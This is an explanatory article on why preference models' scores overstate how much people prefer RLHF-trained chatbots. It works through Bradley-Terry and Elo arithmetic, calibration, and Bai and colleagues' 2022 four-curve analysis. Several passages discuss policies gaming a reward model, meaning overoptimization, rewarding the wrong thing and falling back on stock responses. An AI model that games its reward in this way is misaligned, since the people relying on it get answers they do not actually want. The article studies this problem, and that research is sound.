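# Do preference models overestimate how much people like a model's answers?

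## How preference models turn human choices into scores

A preference model, which many papers call a reward model, is a language model that developers train on human choices between pairs of AI answers. Given a conversation and a candidate response, it returns a number called a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will pick one response over the other. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to check whether the training worked.

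Suppose a developer wants to know how much people prefer a new version of a chatbot to the old one. The preference model's scores imply that people will choose the new version 90% of the time. The developer then pays people to compare the two, and they choose the new version 75% of the time. People do prefer the new version, but the preference model overestimated by how much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a gap in the same direction at the AI company Anthropic. Finding the source of the gap requires knowing how human choices become scores.

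### Collecting the choices

In Bai and colleagues' procedure, a crowdworker (a paid online worker, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk or through Upwork) asks a chatbot for help with any text-based task. The crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest of two responses, writes a follow-up, and then chooses between two new responses. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. For a separate dataset on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour from the chatbot and marked the more harmful of the two responses.

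In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate texts with absolute numbers, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. They had people pick the best of four texts instead. Most later work asks people to compare two texts, often with a scale for marking how strongly they prefer one.

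Bai and colleagues had such a scale but made little use of it. They discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one. They also dropped undecided comparisons when they tested finished models against each other. The win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response beats the other's, therefore covers only comparisons in which the crowdworker had a preference.

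### From choices to a score

To get from choices to numbers, developers assume a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Scores are the logarithms of these strengths. With s(A) and s(B) for the two scores, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

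Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and the percentage creeps towards 100 as the lead grows.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. Researchers choose the zero point by convention. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

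Training starts from an ordinary language model, to which developers add a small final layer that outputs one number. For each comparison in the data, the model scores the chosen and the rejected response, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the person made:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen)))

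The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two units higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two units lower. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

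With enough data of the right kind, training with this loss also pushes the predicted percentages towards the real ones. Suppose people pick the first response in 75% of a large group of similar pairs. The average loss over the group is lowest when the score difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, which the formula converts to exactly 75%. A larger difference would lower the loss on three quarters of the pairs but raise it on the rest by enough to increase the average.

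*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of human judgement. The formula places every response on a single line, so for any responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B and from B to C must add up to the difference from A to C. This is a stronger condition than a consistent order of preference.

### Elo points and win rates

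Researchers often report human verdicts on whole models as Elo scores, after the rating system of chess. For a model rated E points above its opponent,

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−E/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. Bai and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign and do not say which model's rating they subtract from the other's. With the minus sign included here, the higher-rated model wins more often, which agrees with their formula for preference-model scores.

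The ratings are estimated from win counts, again by maximum likelihood. If crowdworkers prefer the new model to another in 750 of 1,000 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 in its favor, and its rating is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points, higher. With more than two models, each still gets a single rating, which has to fit all of its comparisons at once.

The Elo formula and the Bradley-Terry formula describe the same curve in different units. Let E be the lead in Elo points and d the lead in preference-model score. Since 10 equals exp(ln 10), the Elo term 10^(−E/400) equals exp(−E × ln 10 / 400). Setting this equal to the Bradley-Terry term exp(−d) gives E = d × 400 / ln 10, so one unit of score equals about 174 Elo points.

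| Score difference | Elo difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 4 | 695 | 98% |

The choice of unit affects how large a gap looks. In the opening example, the predicted win rate of 90% corresponds to a lead of 2.2 units, or 382 Elo points, and the observed 75% corresponds to 1.1 units, or 191 Elo points. A shortfall of 15 percentage points is therefore half of the predicted lead. Near the top of the scale, halving the lead lowers the win rate by less. If a model is predicted to lead by 4 units but leads by 2, its win rate is only 10 percentage points lower than predicted.

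A developer will usually average a model's scores over many prompts and convert the average lead into a win rate. Because the curve flattens as the lead grows, this can give a higher figure than averaging the win rates for each prompt. Suppose the new chatbot is no better than the old one on half the prompts and leads by 4.4 units on the other half. Its mean lead is 2.2 units, which converts to a 90% win rate. The predicted win rates for the two halves are 50% and 99%, which average about 74%. The 90% figure would therefore be far too high even if the prediction for every prompt were correct.

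### Calibration

A preference model is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the observed ones. For example, when it predicts an 80% chance that a person will choose a response, people should choose that response 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the person picked the higher-scored response. A model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair. If the pairs came in random order, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which response people prefer.

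Researchers check calibration with a reliability curve. They take comparisons that were not used in training, compute the score difference for each pair of responses, and group the pairs by the size of that difference. They then plot how often people picked the higher-scored response in each group against the score difference. If the model were perfectly calibrated, these points would fall on the line given by the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, the formula predicts that people will pick the higher-scored response 90% of the time when the difference is about 2.2. If they pick it only 75% of the time, the point falls well below the line and the model is overconfident.

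Bai and colleagues drew such curves from a test set of 35% of their data, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. The curves for preference models trained only on helpfulness data lay very close to the line. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, the opposite of the error in the opening example. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores could be trusted to predict human choices if the responses resembled the training data and their scores lay within the range that the curves cover.

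A preference model can also rank responses perfectly and get the percentages wrong. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a preference model only needs to rank responses correctly for its usual job, so any transformation of the true scores that keeps their order will do. If a calibrated model gives one response a 75% chance of being preferred over another, doubling all its scores raises that prediction to 90%. The ranking and accuracy don't change, so high accuracy doesn't rule out overestimation.

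### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference model replaces the human judge while a chatbot trains. Stiennon and colleagues first collect human comparisons, then train a preference model on them, and finally train the chatbot, called the policy at this stage, to raise the preference model's score. In this last step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues ran this loop on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 more written by a language model. They saved copies of the policy, called snapshots, at different points in training, which crowdworkers could later compare. RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chatbot. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics,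 where a program can check the answer and the developer does not need to model preferences.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same scores, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer draws n responses from the model, scores them all with the preference model, and shows the user only the top one. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 responses when they collected data this way. In a separate test with 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses, crowdworkers' ratings clearly rose with the number of responses. Doubling every score would not change which response is shown, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

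Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both move the chatbot's output away from what the original model would have written, and KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over responses written by the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the original model. If the two are identical, it is zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact expression for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 3.2 for 64 responses. Bai and colleagues use the rougher ln n, which gives 4.2. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

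During training, most RLHF systems subtract a KL divergence penalty from the score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on. The penalty's strength depends on its weight, which Bai and colleagues set at 0.001. They typically saw KL divergences below 100, so their penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of score, or 17 Elo points. They thought it might be unnecessary.

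### What depends on the scores

When the scores are used for training, exaggerating them all by the same factor does little harm. Doubling every score doesn't change how the responses rank, and in reinforcement learning it mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the score. Uneven exaggeration is more harmful because the policy can raise its score by writing more of the kind of response the preference model overrates, whether or not people like it.

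The scores also serve as a cheap substitute for human evaluation, and in that use even a uniform exaggeration misleads. A developer who sees a predicted win rate of 90% when the true rate is 75% may train for too long, or credit a costly new dataset with a gain that users will hardly notice. Developers are drawn to the substitute because measuring human preferences precisely takes many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a measured win rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 1,900. Bai and colleagues call fresh human tests slow and expensive, and for part of their work they judged policies with a second preference model, trained on a separate half of the data. Gao and colleagues used a large preference model in place of human raters throughout, because they needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from people.

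The price of human preference data also discourages teams from using it. Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000, and reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made preference models. These teams have no human choices of their own to check the scores against.

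## The 2022 experiment that found the gap

Bai and colleagues used their preference model to score snapshots of their final chatbots, and crowdworkers compared the same snapshots in live conversations. The reliability curves had given the researchers reason to expect the scores to match the crowdworkers' choices, at least on familiar kinds of response. Crowdworkers came to prefer the chatbots as training went on, but by considerably less than the scores implied.

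### The policies

All the snapshots came from policies with 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the project. Bai and colleagues trained these policies on data they refreshed about once a week for five weeks. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new preference model on the mixture and trained new policies against it.

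Bai and colleagues ended up with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. About 44,000 came from conversations with the original chatbot, 52,000 from best-of-n sampling and 22,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Fewer than one in five therefore trained the preference model on the kind of response that the snapshots would write. The final preference model was also least accurate on that kind, agreeing with crowdworkers on 67% of held-out comparisons from the trained policies, compared with 70% for best-of-n sampling and 74% for the original chatbot. Bai and colleagues thought accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart.

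The original chatbot is the first snapshot of every run. Bai and colleagues made it by context distillation, a method from Askell and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before the user's request. They then trained the model to respond the same way without the samples.

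During reinforcement learning, the policy received a conversation that ended with a human message and wrote a single response of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other models had written any earlier assistant turns. The preference model then scored the response in the context of everything before it. Bai and colleagues wanted to train on several turns in future work, but this would have required a second model to play the human.

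To predict each snapshot's Elo score, Bai and colleagues had it respond to a set of held-out prompts, scored the responses with the preference model, and converted the average into Elo points at about 174 per unit of score. They call the result the naive prediction.

### The live test

In the live test, a crowdworker chats with two snapshots at once, using the same routine as in training data collection. Each snapshot writes one response per turn, the worker picks one of the two, and the conversation continues from it. Each pick counts as one win. After a few turns, each snapshot is continuing a conversation that keeps only the responses the worker picked, some of which the other snapshot may have written.

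Askell and colleagues had designed this test for their earlier paper. They randomised which model appeared as "A" and which as "B", in case workers favoured one position. They also slowed the text to the speed of the slowest model, so that workers couldn't easily recognise a model by its pace. They warned that a weak model might spoil the early turns and so limit the topics of later ones.

Bai and colleagues dropped top-p sampling, which Askell and colleagues had used to exclude the least likely words at each step, for all snapshots. They had found that people liked their trained policies better without it, presumably because the policies had trained without it. Because neither training nor the live test used top-p sampling, the sampling method is an unlikely source of the gap.

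### Fitting the ratings

Bai and colleagues turn the picks into Elo scores by maximum likelihood. For two snapshots A and B with N(A) and N(B) wins,

log-likelihood = −N(A) × ln(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))) − N(B) × ln(1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is a snapshot's Elo score divided by 174. Apart from the sign, each term is the training loss of a preference model, multiplied by the number of wins. The fit therefore works like a very small preference model, with one adjustable number per snapshot and no information about the text of the responses.

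Bai and colleagues add up these terms for all pairs of snapshots, choose the ratings that give the highest total, and set the original chatbot's rating to zero. The predicted and human ratings therefore both start at zero, and a gap can appear only at later snapshots.

Sometimes no set of ratings can match every win rate. Suppose crowdworkers compare the original chatbot, a middle snapshot and a late snapshot, with equally many comparisons for each pair. They choose the middle snapshot over the original 75% of the time, and the late snapshot over the middle one 75% of the time. Ratings that matched both results would predict that they choose the late snapshot over the original 90% of the time, but they do so only 80% of the time. The best-fitting ratings are 0, 149 and 298 points, which imply win rates of 70%, 70% and 85%. Each snapshot's published rating is also a best fit, so it depends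 on which models the snapshot was compared with and how often.

Bai and colleagues dropped undecided comparisons, which tends to exaggerate the human preference. If a snapshot wins 50 comparisons and loses 30, with 20 undecided, dropping the undecided ones gives it a win rate of 62.5%, or a lead of 89 Elo points. Counting each as half a win would give 60%, or 70 points. Dropping them therefore raises the human rating towards the preference model's prediction, so it can't have created the overestimate.

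The precision of such ratings depends on the number of comparisons. For example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, used the same test with 10,274 helpfulness comparisons for 24 snapshots. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so there were about 860 comparisons per snapshot. At a win rate near 50%, that many comparisons give a standard error of about 12 Elo points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the standard error formula treats every pick as independent, while several picks come from the same conversation and the same worker.

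### The overestimate and its proposed causes

Bai and colleagues report that the naive predictions "significantly overestimate the empirical Elos", by which they mean the ratings fitted to the crowdworkers' picks. The size of the gap appears only in a plot, and their text gives no numbers for it. They attribute it to a combination of three factors:

- **Different conversations:** in the live test the two competing snapshots write all the assistant's turns, whereas on held-out prompts a snapshot adds one response to a conversation that other models began.
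- **Scores that do not add up:** two leads of 2 units may each be well calibrated and still amount to a combined lead of less than 4.
- **Errors on optimised responses:** the preference model's preference for the trained policy's responses doesn't match the preference of real people.

These factors could all operate at once, but they have different implications. If the conversations caused the gap, the preference model may be right about the responses it scored, and the developer was wrong to expect the same result elsewhere. If the preference model misjudges optimised responses, training has partly rewarded the wrong thing.

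### The four curves

To explore the factors, Bai and colleagues rated the snapshots in four ways and plotted a curve for each. Every curve after the first differs from the previous one in one respect.

| Curve | Conversations | Judge | Basis of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Preference model | Mean score |
| Mean score on crowdworker data | Live test | Preference model | Mean score |
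| Preference-model ranking on crowdworker data | Live test | Preference model | Wins, with the higher score winning |
| Crowdworker preferences | Live test | Crowdworkers | Wins, as picked by people |

The distances between the curves divide the gap into parts. As an invented example, suppose the naive prediction for a snapshot is 400 Elo points and the crowdworkers' rating is 200. If the mean score on the live conversations is 300, switching to those conversations accounts for 100 points of the 200-point gap, and the remaining steps account for the other 100.

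Bai and colleagues keep the preference model and the averaging, but replace the held-out prompts with the conversations from the live test. A drop between these curves means that the snapshots' preference model scores improve less in conversations with crowdworkers than on the held-out prompts. This step uses no human judgement.

The comparison is imperfect because the zero point of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. These differences cancel on the held-out prompts, since every snapshot responds to the same ones. In the live test, two opponents respond to the same messages, but other snapshots take part in other conversations. If the late snapshots happened to get requests that score high whatever the response, their averages would rise even if their responses were no better. Bai and colleagues describe no correction for this.

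It is also unclear whether the policy had trained on the prompts used for the naive prediction. The main description of the experiment calls them held-out, but the plot's caption refers to "RLHF training prompts". If the policy had trained on them, that could explain part of the drop.

The next curve uses the same conversations and the same preference model, but ignores the size of the scores. Bai and colleagues treat the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preference model's pick, and fit new Elo scores to these picks exactly as they do with human picks. This is meant to separate two kinds of error. If the preference model puts responses in the right order but exaggerates the distance between them, its picks would match the crowdworkers' picks, and the new curve should fall to the level of the human one. If it also gets the order wrong, some of the gap should remain. The test is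 imperfect because a lead of 0.1 units now counts for as much as a lead of 4.

The last step replaces the preference model's picks with crowdworkers' picks. The conversations, response pairs and fitting method stay the same, so any difference between the two curves must come from pairs on which the preference model and the crowdworkers disagree. This comparison is the experiment's most direct evidence about the preference model's errors on optimised responses, although careless or inconsistent human picks could also make the curves differ.

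None of the steps isolates the effect of scores that don't add up. The curves based on mean scores rely on additivity, and the curves based on wins assign each snapshot a single rating whether or not the win rates are consistent with one another. Bai and colleagues list non-additive scores as a cause, but their four curves don't show how much they contribute.

### How Bai and colleagues read the curves

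Bai and colleagues describe the effect of changing the conversations as "very significant" and say that it explains a significant proportion of the discrepancy. In their main text, they call the robustness failure "apparent" because much of what looked like the policy fooling the preference model went away once they scored the conversations that the crowdworkers had actually judged.

Switching from scores to rankings made no significant difference. If the preference model ordered responses as people do and only exaggerated the distances between them, the switch would have produced a clear drop. The result therefore counts against that simple explanation, though the weakness of the ranking curve limits how strongly.

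Bai and colleagues attribute a significant proportion of the gap to the change of conversations, but not all of it. The steps between the curves add up to the total gap, so if the switch to rankings contributed little, most of the remainder must lie between the preference model's picks and the crowdworkers' picks. Bai and colleagues' explanation therefore leaves room for real errors by the preference model on the snapshots' responses. In a separate experiment, they trained policies against one preference model and scored them with another. The two models' scores diverged as training continued, which supports the possibility of such errors.

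The preference model gave the snapshots a smaller lead over the original chatbot in live conversations than on the held-out prompts, but the experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth, because it includes no human picks on the held-out prompts. The snapshots may really have been much better than the original chatbot at adding one response to an existing conversation, and only somewhat better at holding a conversation of their own. Or the preference model may have overrated them on the held-out prompts.

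### Limits of the experiment

The result comes from one laboratory, one family of models and one stage of one project. Bai and colleagues did not repeat the four-curve analysis with other preference models or with policies of other sizes, so it is unclear whether the gap would divide up the same way elsewhere. They also relied on a narrow group of people. Early on, roughly 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of the data, and Bai and colleagues chose the workers they kept from this group.

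The comparison covers only helpfulness, even for the policy that Bai and colleagues trained to be both helpful and harmless. The gap on harmlessness might well have been larger. In an earlier round of training, they found that their policy's scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the range of the comparison data, while its scores on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour had climbed to the upper edge of that range. The preference model had few training examples with scores that high, and the policy had come to rely on stock responses, such as telling anyone who expressed displeasure to seek therapy.

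The preference model may have had an advantage in the live conversations. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues say they included comparisons between models in their training data. The preference model that trained the final policy can't have learned from comparisons between that policy's snapshots, which did not exist yet, but it may well have learned from live comparisons between earlier models, made by some of the same workers in the same interface. This would bring its picks closer to the crowdworkers' picks, so the remaining error would look smaller than for a preference model trained without such comparisons.

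The human ratings can also shift, depending partly on who is judging and what they are used to. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the Elo scores of untrained chatbots of different sizes were closer together than comparable scores in Askell and colleagues' test. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change in sampling. They also suggest that the workforce may have changed, or that workers may have expected more after talking mostly to better chatbots.

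### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the four-curve analysis, though the live test remained in use. *Constitutional AI* plots crowdworkers' Elo scores during training, much as Bai and colleagues did, but without the preference model's predictions for comparison. It repeats the warning that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, and advises readers to treat its own preference-model results with caution.

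The same paper describes its live conversations as "similar in distribution to, but distinct from" the training data. If this was also true of the earlier test, it is harder to explain why changing the conversations had such a large effect. Perhaps crowdworkers ask for similar things in both settings, but the assistant's earlier turns differ because the competing snapshots write them in the live conversations.

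*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used the live test to compare a chatbot trained on principles drawn from public input with two others. It collected 500 comparisons for each pair and reports the Elo scores implied by people's choices. The differences were small, at most 22 points. If someone ran a preference model over the recorded conversations, data of this kind would be enough for three of the four curves. The fourth, the naive prediction, would also require responses to held-out prompts.

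The closest later comparison between scores and human ratings uses public data. *CHARM* (2025) averaged five preference models' scores for responses from a range of chatbots and compared the averages with the chatbots' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Chatbots with higher Elo scores generally received higher scores from the preference models too, but there were clear exceptions. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had tuned on preference data, sometimes scored higher than chatbots that visitors rated far above it.

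*CHARM* compares the equivalents of the 2022 experiment's naive prediction and human ratings, leaving out the two curves in between. The preference model scores responses to a fixed set of test prompts, AlpacaEval, while the Elo scores are based on whatever visitors to the website chose to ask. An inflated score could therefore reflect a difference in prompts, an error by the preference model, or both.

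LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* addresses the related question of whether preference models that do well on a benchmark also produce chatbots that people like. It correlates the preference models' benchmark results with the Chatbot Arena rankings of models trained using them. This helps a developer choose between preference models, but it can't reveal an overestimate, because the rankings and the correlation between them would stay the same if every preference model predicted twice the true lead.

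## Different conversations as the cause

The trained snapshots may lead by more when they add one response to an existing conversation than when they take part in a whole one. If so, the naive prediction will exceed the crowdworkers' rating even if the preference model makes no mistakes.

The drop between the first two of the four curves supports this explanation. Bai and colleagues call the shift in conversations "surprisingly non-trivial". Careless human picks can hardly explain the drop, because neither curve includes them.

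Bai and colleagues point to who wrote the earlier turns and to how crowdworkers behave, but they do not explain why either would shrink the lead rather than widen it. Readers have to infer the possible mechanisms from how the two tests work.

### How the lead could shrink

Suppose a crowdworker comparing the original chatbot with a late snapshot asks for help planning a week of meals. The original chatbot writes a vague paragraph about healthy eating, and the late snapshot writes a plan for each day. The worker picks the plan, so the conversation continues from it, without the vague paragraph. When the worker then asks for a shopping list, both models have the plan in their context. The original chatbot can reuse the plan's dishes and layout instead of having to come up with its own, so its second response is better than it would have been without the late snapshot's help.

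The late snapshot gets the same plan, but it would probably have written a good list anyway, so its lead falls. If it leads by 2 units of score on the first turn and by 1.2 on each of the next three, it wins 88% of first turns and 77% of later ones, or 80% overall, which corresponds to 237 Elo points. A developer who measured only the first-turn lead would have predicted 347. The reverse can also happen, because if the original chatbot wins a turn, the late snapshot has to continue from a weaker response.

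A shared history can't explain the difference by itself, because every snapshot also continues from the same history on the held-out prompts, and crowdworkers had usually built that history by picking the better response at each turn. For this explanation to work, the live histories must also be better than the held-out ones, or closer to what the late snapshot would write. This is plausible, because late snapshots win many of the live turns, while the original chatbot produced over a third of the helpfulness comparisons.

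The policy's training alone could shrink its lead. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives in use. A policy that trains only on the last response of existing conversations learns to respond well to those histories. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier responses, and some of its skill may not carry over. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on single responses in this way. The original chatbot had no such training, so its responses should worsen less when the histories change.

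Gao, Zhan and colleagues tested a remedy in which the current policy generates the conversation history. Their method generates two different responses at a randomly chosen turn, continues both conversations to the end, and trains the policy on the difference between the preference model's scores for the two full conversations. In later turns, the resulting chatbot had higher win rates than chatbots trained with single-turn methods. This fits the covariate-shift account, but a language model simulated the user and GPT-4 judged the responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mismatch matters to people.

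The topics may also differ, because crowdworkers in the live test could ask about anything. In the training runs for which Bai and colleagues give numbers, a language model had written nearly three quarters of the prompts, imitating about ten good human queries at a time. If the held-out prompts had a similar mix, many would be typical requests like those the policy was trained on.

Bai and colleagues also discouraged repetition, so workers who had done the task many times may have turned to "more esoteric interactions". They mention this as a caveat about their data and do not connect it to the gap. Strange requests could narrow the trained snapshot's lead if both models handle them so badly that the worker has little to choose between, or widen it if only the trained snapshot handles them well. Because the effect could go either way, this explanation is weaker than the other two.

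### Evidence on inherited histories

A model's earlier responses affect its later ones, though often only slightly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier assistant response with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the models' earlier responses had slightly lowered their scores on average.

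In a second experiment, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, then replaced one response at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer, although most replacements made no difference. A weak model that continues from a rival's response would avoid some of the harm its own response might have done to later answers.

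In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of factual question answering over several turns, an accurate dialogue history led to better answers than no history. When the researchers added increasingly severe errors to GPT-4o's history, its answers became steadily less factual.

The shared-history argument requires weak models to gain more than strong ones from the same history, but neither study measured this or used human judges. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, where they had crowdworkers compare versions of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot in two ways. In one, workers picked a response at every turn, as in Bai and colleagues' live test. In the other, workers read two separate conversations, each between a person and one model, and chose the model they would rather talk to.

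The table shows how often workers preferred the main model, which has 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle column, a conversation counts as a win if the model won most of the turns after the first.

| Opponent | Shared history, by turn | Shared history, by conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with no minimum response length | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| Smaller model with 90 million parameters | 48% | 49% | 56% |
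| Same-sized model without dialogue training | 80% | 93% | 70% |

The middle column is a fairer comparison with the separate conversations than the results by turn are, because a verdict on a whole conversation combines several turns, which tends to push win rates away from 50%. In the middle column, the differences for the first two opponents are 3 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with only about 40 conversations behind each figure. The differences are larger in the results by turn, where a shared history seems to narrow the lead against those opponents.

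The lead over the third opponent was much wider when the two models shared a conversation history. Smith and colleagues suggest that this opponent's responses often made little sense in context, which was obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Its rival's good responses earlier in the conversation evidently didn't make up for this.

If the shared-history argument is right, the better model's lead should also be largest on the first turn, before the two models share any history. But Smith and colleagues found that win rates were closer to 50% in the first turn or two and tended to rise later. However, their conversations all opened with "Hi!", and the greetings that followed gave workers little to judge, whereas Bai and colleagues' workers could ask for real help straight away. Smith and colleagues' result counts against a strong version of the argument, but it came from small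 chatbots making conversation, and assistants that help with tasks might behave differently.

### Preference models on changed inputs

New conversations could also make the preference model less reliable. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation and about equally accurate on all later ones. Longer conversations therefore did not reduce accuracy much, at least when they resembled the training data.

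LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one openly available preference model on inputs that did not resemble its training data. They used the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, in which the prompt is a text and the two responses are summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and used the English originals as the comparison that did resemble the training data.

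They measured accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the probability that the preference model gave to its own choice. They took the difference between the average probability and the share of correct choices in each group, then averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

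| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered the preference model's accuracy by 2 points and improved its calibration. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost 7 points and made calibration worse. The pattern was the same in all three languages. LeVine and colleagues attribute the poor calibration on translated responses to overconfidence. If all the calibration errors were overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 87% on the English data and 86% with translated responses, even though its accuracy was almost 7 points lower on the translated responses.

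LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in gradually increasing amounts. Changes to the prompts again had little effect on calibration. When they altered the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the preference model became overconfident. When they altered the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original data. LeVine and colleagues warn that scrambled text doesn't represent any real change in inputs, and that the original human preferences may no longer apply to it.

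For a preference model, the prompt is everything before the response, including the assistant's earlier turns. Switching from held-out prompts to live conversations is therefore a change of prompts, which had little effect on performance in LeVine and colleagues' tests. Yet the switch considerably lowered the trained snapshots' predicted lead in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment. The two results are compatible because LeVine and colleagues translated the prompts but kept the same summaries, while Bai and colleagues' snapshots wrote new responses to the live conversations. If the new responses were closer to one another in quality, the smaller predicted lead could have been accurate.

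This is only modest support, because LeVine and colleagues tested a single preference model, and it was poorly calibrated even on the English data. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness models, by contrast, were well calibrated on familiar data. Nobody asked people to compare the translated summaries again, so the test assumes that their preferences would stay the same after translation.

A less reassuring possible explanation for the small effect of the prompts is that the preference model largely ignored them when judging the summaries. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. In a conversation, a preference model like this could give a high score to a polished response that ignores what the user asked for two turns earlier. A crowdworker who had written the request would be more likely to notice.

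Newer preference models are also sensitive to changes in wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used 28 alterations that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. All ten models became less accurate, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing. For some, swapping the format of the final answer in mathematics problems alone lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

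Wu and colleagues also trained their own preference model in the standard way. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 93.6% to 78.3% across all the alterations. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points on ordinary chat and about 12 on safety questions. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the overall drop in chat accuracy, but lowered accuracy on the original chat questions to 90.5%.

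Many of these alterations change the prompt and the responses together, so they don't show which matters more. Accuracy also measures only whether the better response gets the higher score, and a less accurate preference model can overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's lead. Some alterations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy, which is more relevant to the naive prediction because it averages scores. A change in how people phrase their requests could therefore move the prediction even if the same responses kept winning.

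### Is the preference model wrong?

Suppose the naive prediction is a win rate of 88%, but crowdworkers in the live test choose the trained snapshot 75% of the time. If people comparing responses to the held-out prompts would choose it 88% of the time, as predicted, the only mistake was expecting the same result in live conversations. A better preference model wouldn't close this gap, and the policy wouldn't have got its high score by exploiting the preference model's errors.

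There are no human picks on the held-out prompts to settle this, but it's plausible that people would have preferred the trained snapshots by a wider margin on those prompts than in the live test, since the policy had been trained to add single responses. Even so, the difference in conversations could explain only the gap between the first two curves, not the preference model's disagreements with crowdworkers about the live responses.

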